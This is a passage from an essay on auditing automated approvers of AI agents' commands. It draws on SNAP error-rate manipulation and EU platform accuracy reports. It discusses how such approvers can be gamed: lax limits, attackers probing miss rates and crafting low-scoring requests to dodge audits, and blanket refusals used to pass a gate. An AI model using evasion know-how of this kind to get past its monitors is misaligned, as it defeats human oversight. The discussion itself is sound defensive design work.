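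USDA OIG, the Agriculture Department's inspector general, reported in 2015 that consultants or review committees had softened errors before reporting them in all eight states it visited. The consultants trained reviewers to look for ways to clear a case after finding an error. A reviewer might ask for more pay slips, hoping that averaging over a longer period would bring the household's income closer to the recorded figure. In one case, a reviewer found that a household had received too much, then worked with the recipient to find prescription costs that would offset the error. Cases that looked correct did not get this scrutiny. One state sent 53 errors to a committee, which reduced or removed 16 of them and lowered the state's reported error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

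In seven of the states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before they hired a consultant to the year after. The agency that runs SNAP objected that other factors could explain the drop. Chance could also explain part of it, since states probably hired consultants after unusually bad years. The case notes are stronger evidence because they record reviewers trying to erase particular errors.

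Later events support the inspector general. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* says the department could not calculate a national rate for 2015 because it had found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies. The Justice Department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* reports that this was the ninth settlement, that eight of the nine were with state agencies, and that the total recovered was more than $67 million. The settlements resolved allegations without any finding of liability. Agri-Pulse reported that in Wisconsin the consultants' pay depended on the state winning a bonus.

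The same practice would make a gate much less reliable. Suppose an approver's true error rate is exactly 0.5%, and the gate allows at most 12 errors in 3,900 audits. If a committee cleared three in ten of the errors that auditors found, the approver's chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 40%.

The inspector general recommended that the federal agency consider reviewing all the cases itself or giving the work to a third party. A National Academies panel had called for wholly federal reviews in 1987. States still carry out the first review in 2026.

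An approver's maker can avoid the worst of these problems with a few rules:

- Somebody outside the approver's team draws the sample, from a log that the team can't edit.
- The auditors' pay and promotion don't depend on the result.
- Auditors record their verdicts before the approver's team sees them.
- Any second review covers approvals that the auditors passed as well as those they condemned, with the same effort spent on each.

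An outside firm is not automatically independent, because the maker can replace it after a bad report. A regulator or a group of customers could choose the firm instead.

Incident records offer a limited check on the auditors. If confirmed false approvals exceed the audit's upper bound, the two sets of records may cover different periods, or the auditors may be missing errors. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the audit is sound, this happens no more often than the bound's stated failure rate, however bad the system is. The check can therefore reveal a faulty audit but not an approver that is getting worse.

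### What happened when the stakes rose

A law passed in July 2025 will make states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027, based on their error rates. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state will pay nothing if its rate is below 6%, 5% of benefits if the rate is from 6% to just under 8%, 10% from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% at 10% or above. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026).

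The law uses the estimated rate without accounting for its uncertainty. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) calculate that a typical state's 95% interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, while the middle steps of the scale are 2 points wide. Illinois's estimated rate was 9.91% in 2023. If reviewers had drawn a new sample with the same uncertainty, the state would have had a 51% chance of owing 10% of benefits and a 46% chance of owing 15%. Narrowing the typical interval to 2 points would take nearly five times as many reviews.

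An older penalty, still in force, treats uncertainty differently. The government can fine a state only if the lower confidence bound on its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate two years in a row. This gives the state the benefit of the doubt, which is sensible for a punishment. The gate tests the upper bound instead because it grants a power, and doubt should then count against the approver. The 2025 law makes no allowance for uncertainty in either direction, so many of the bills depend on chance.

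*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that the formula also rewards some bad decisions. The formula doesn't count denying food aid to an eligible household as an error. It also ignores overpayments and underpayments of up to $58 a month to eligible households, so a household that should get $300 but receives $358 counts as correctly paid. The extra $58 even slightly lowers the state's error rate by increasing total payments. States also gain by enrolling households whose circumstances are easy to verify and lose by enrolling those whose circumstances are not.

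These incentives may not have had much effect yet. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, but Corinth found no link between the strength of a state's incentive to cut errors and the size of its decline. The comparison can't rule out an effect that was similar in every state.

Some states have responded by putting more work into checking cases. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, which argues for keeping the penalty, reports that Indiana funded 65 positions for a team that checks additional cases before the state pays. Indiana's preliminary error rate for 2026 is 6.06%, down from 9.77%. Thirty-eight states and Washington, D.C. report lower rates than in 2025, but federal reviewers have not verified the figures. Arizona's rate fell from 10.80% to 6.48%, while its caseload fell by half. Better checks could have lowered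 the rate, but so could the loss of households that were hard to verify.

The law also lets states with error rates above about 13.3% pay later, so a state just below that level could gain by making more mistakes. Cato, citing reports from New Mexico and Maryland, warns that officials may have noticed this incentive.

A gate for an approver can avoid these faults. It should limit false refusals as well as false approvals, or the maker could pass by having the approver refuse every doubtful request. It should never restrict an approver less for a very bad result than for a moderately bad one. The warning zone keeps one extra error in the sample from removing all of the approver's powers at once.

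### What European platforms have to publish

One reason to publish an approver's measured accuracy is that a false approval can harm people who can't inspect the maker's private figures, such as a company that buys an agent or a customer whose data the agent handles. Publishing the limit along with the result also makes it harder for the maker to relax the limit quietly.

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The template for accuracy, precision and recall, which applied from July 2025, also covers the method behind the figures.

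The Digital Services Act doesn't define how to measure accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the law doesn't specify which cases to test or who decides the right answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform that bases its accuracy figure on appeals could improve the figure by granting fewer appeals.

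Trujillo and colleagues found large differences in how platforms broke down their figures in the first reports under the new template. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The figures themselves suggest that the platforms tested very different sets of cases. If a share v of the tested cases broke the rules, then accuracy A, precision P and recall R must satisfy

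1 − A = v × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P) / P].

The first term in the brackets counts missed violations and the second counts wrongful removals. Solving for v gives the last column of the table.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
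| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145%, which is impossible |

TikTok's figures seem to come mostly from posts that somebody had already flagged, and Facebook's from posts in general, so comparing their recall doesn't show which platform misses more. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of cases. Snapchat may have averaged them across countries in different ways.

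Trujillo and colleagues found that even simple counts disagreed when they compared the reports with a public database to which platforms must submit each moderation decision. YouTube reported that it had removed or otherwise restricted user content about 30 million times on its own initiative for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000 of these actions. Facebook's two totals differed by about 7%.

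The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit under Article 37. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant answers to disclosures that outsiders can't verify. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's filings by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, cites earlier research showing that transparency alone does not ensure accountability. The filings support that view, although publishing them did let outsiders find the inconsistencies.

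The duty covers content moderation, so it doesn't apply to an approver of shell commands or code changes. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires makers of high-risk systems to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but coding agents are not a category of their own.

### Objections and replies

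States could manipulate their SNAP error rates because they reviewed their own cases and the formula ignored wrongful denials. A gate can correct both faults, so SNAP doesn't prove critics' claim that people will manipulate any number that decides money or power. A maker could still choose a limit so lax that its approver always passes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a company should have to publish the same target it uses internally and explain every change publicly. Publishing a lax limit at least lets outsiders criticise it.

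Publishing the approver's overall error rate would help attackers little. If the approver misses 21% of bad requests, an attacker will get one through after about five tries on average, and can learn the rate by trying. A detailed list of the commands that the approver misses most often is more dangerous. The maker can give that list to auditors and regulators immediately and publish it after fixing the faults. It should also keep the audit's risk score secret, so that attackers can't design requests to score low and avoid an audit. If they try anyway, the minimum audit probability ensures that every request still has some chance of being audited.

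Companies may also regard their error rates as commercial secrets. A rate, its upper bound and the number of audits reveal how good the product is, which buyers have a fair claim to know before they hand over control of their systems. These figures don't reveal how many customers a company has or how its approver works. A company with a strong reason for secrecy could show them to customers under a confidentiality agreement, but they would then not get the public scrutiny that exposed the problems in the platforms' filings.

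Those filings show that false comparisons are a real danger. Comparing overall error rates can mislead even when both audits are honest. Suppose a second company uses the approver from the running example, with the same error rate in each class, but 10% of its approvals are high-stakes instead of 2%, and 82% are routine instead of 90%. Its overall false-approval rate is 0.36% instead of 0.21%, although the approver is no worse. Publishing the rate for each class solves this, because readers can then apply both companies' rates to the same mix of requests. Readers also need to know what each company counts as high-stakes. A shared set of test cases would help, although makers might tune their approvers to it.

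Some people argue that an approver should be judged against the person it replaces, since a fixed limit might exclude an approver that is far from perfect but much better than people. At the rates in Anthropic's study of paid testers, if a limit barred the classifier and 1,000 dangerous commands went to the testers instead, false approvals would rise from 110 to 864.

This is a good argument against automatically falling back on a human who clicks through prompts. The organisation should measure its approver and its fallback the same way, by sending each a random share of requests and having auditors judge the decisions without knowing who made them. If people do worse, the organisation should respond to a failed gate with something safer than either, such as running the command in a disposable copy of the system or removing the agent's access to the production database.

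The human standard is a less convincing reason to set no limit at all. A person who approves a few dozen commands a day can do limited damage, while one automated approver may decide millions of requests and make the same mistake every time a certain kind of command appears. An attacker who finds that mistake can exploit it wherever the approver runs. Being more accurate than a tired person is a good reason to let an approver take over that person's approvals, but it doesn't justify giving the approver powers that nobody would have given the person.
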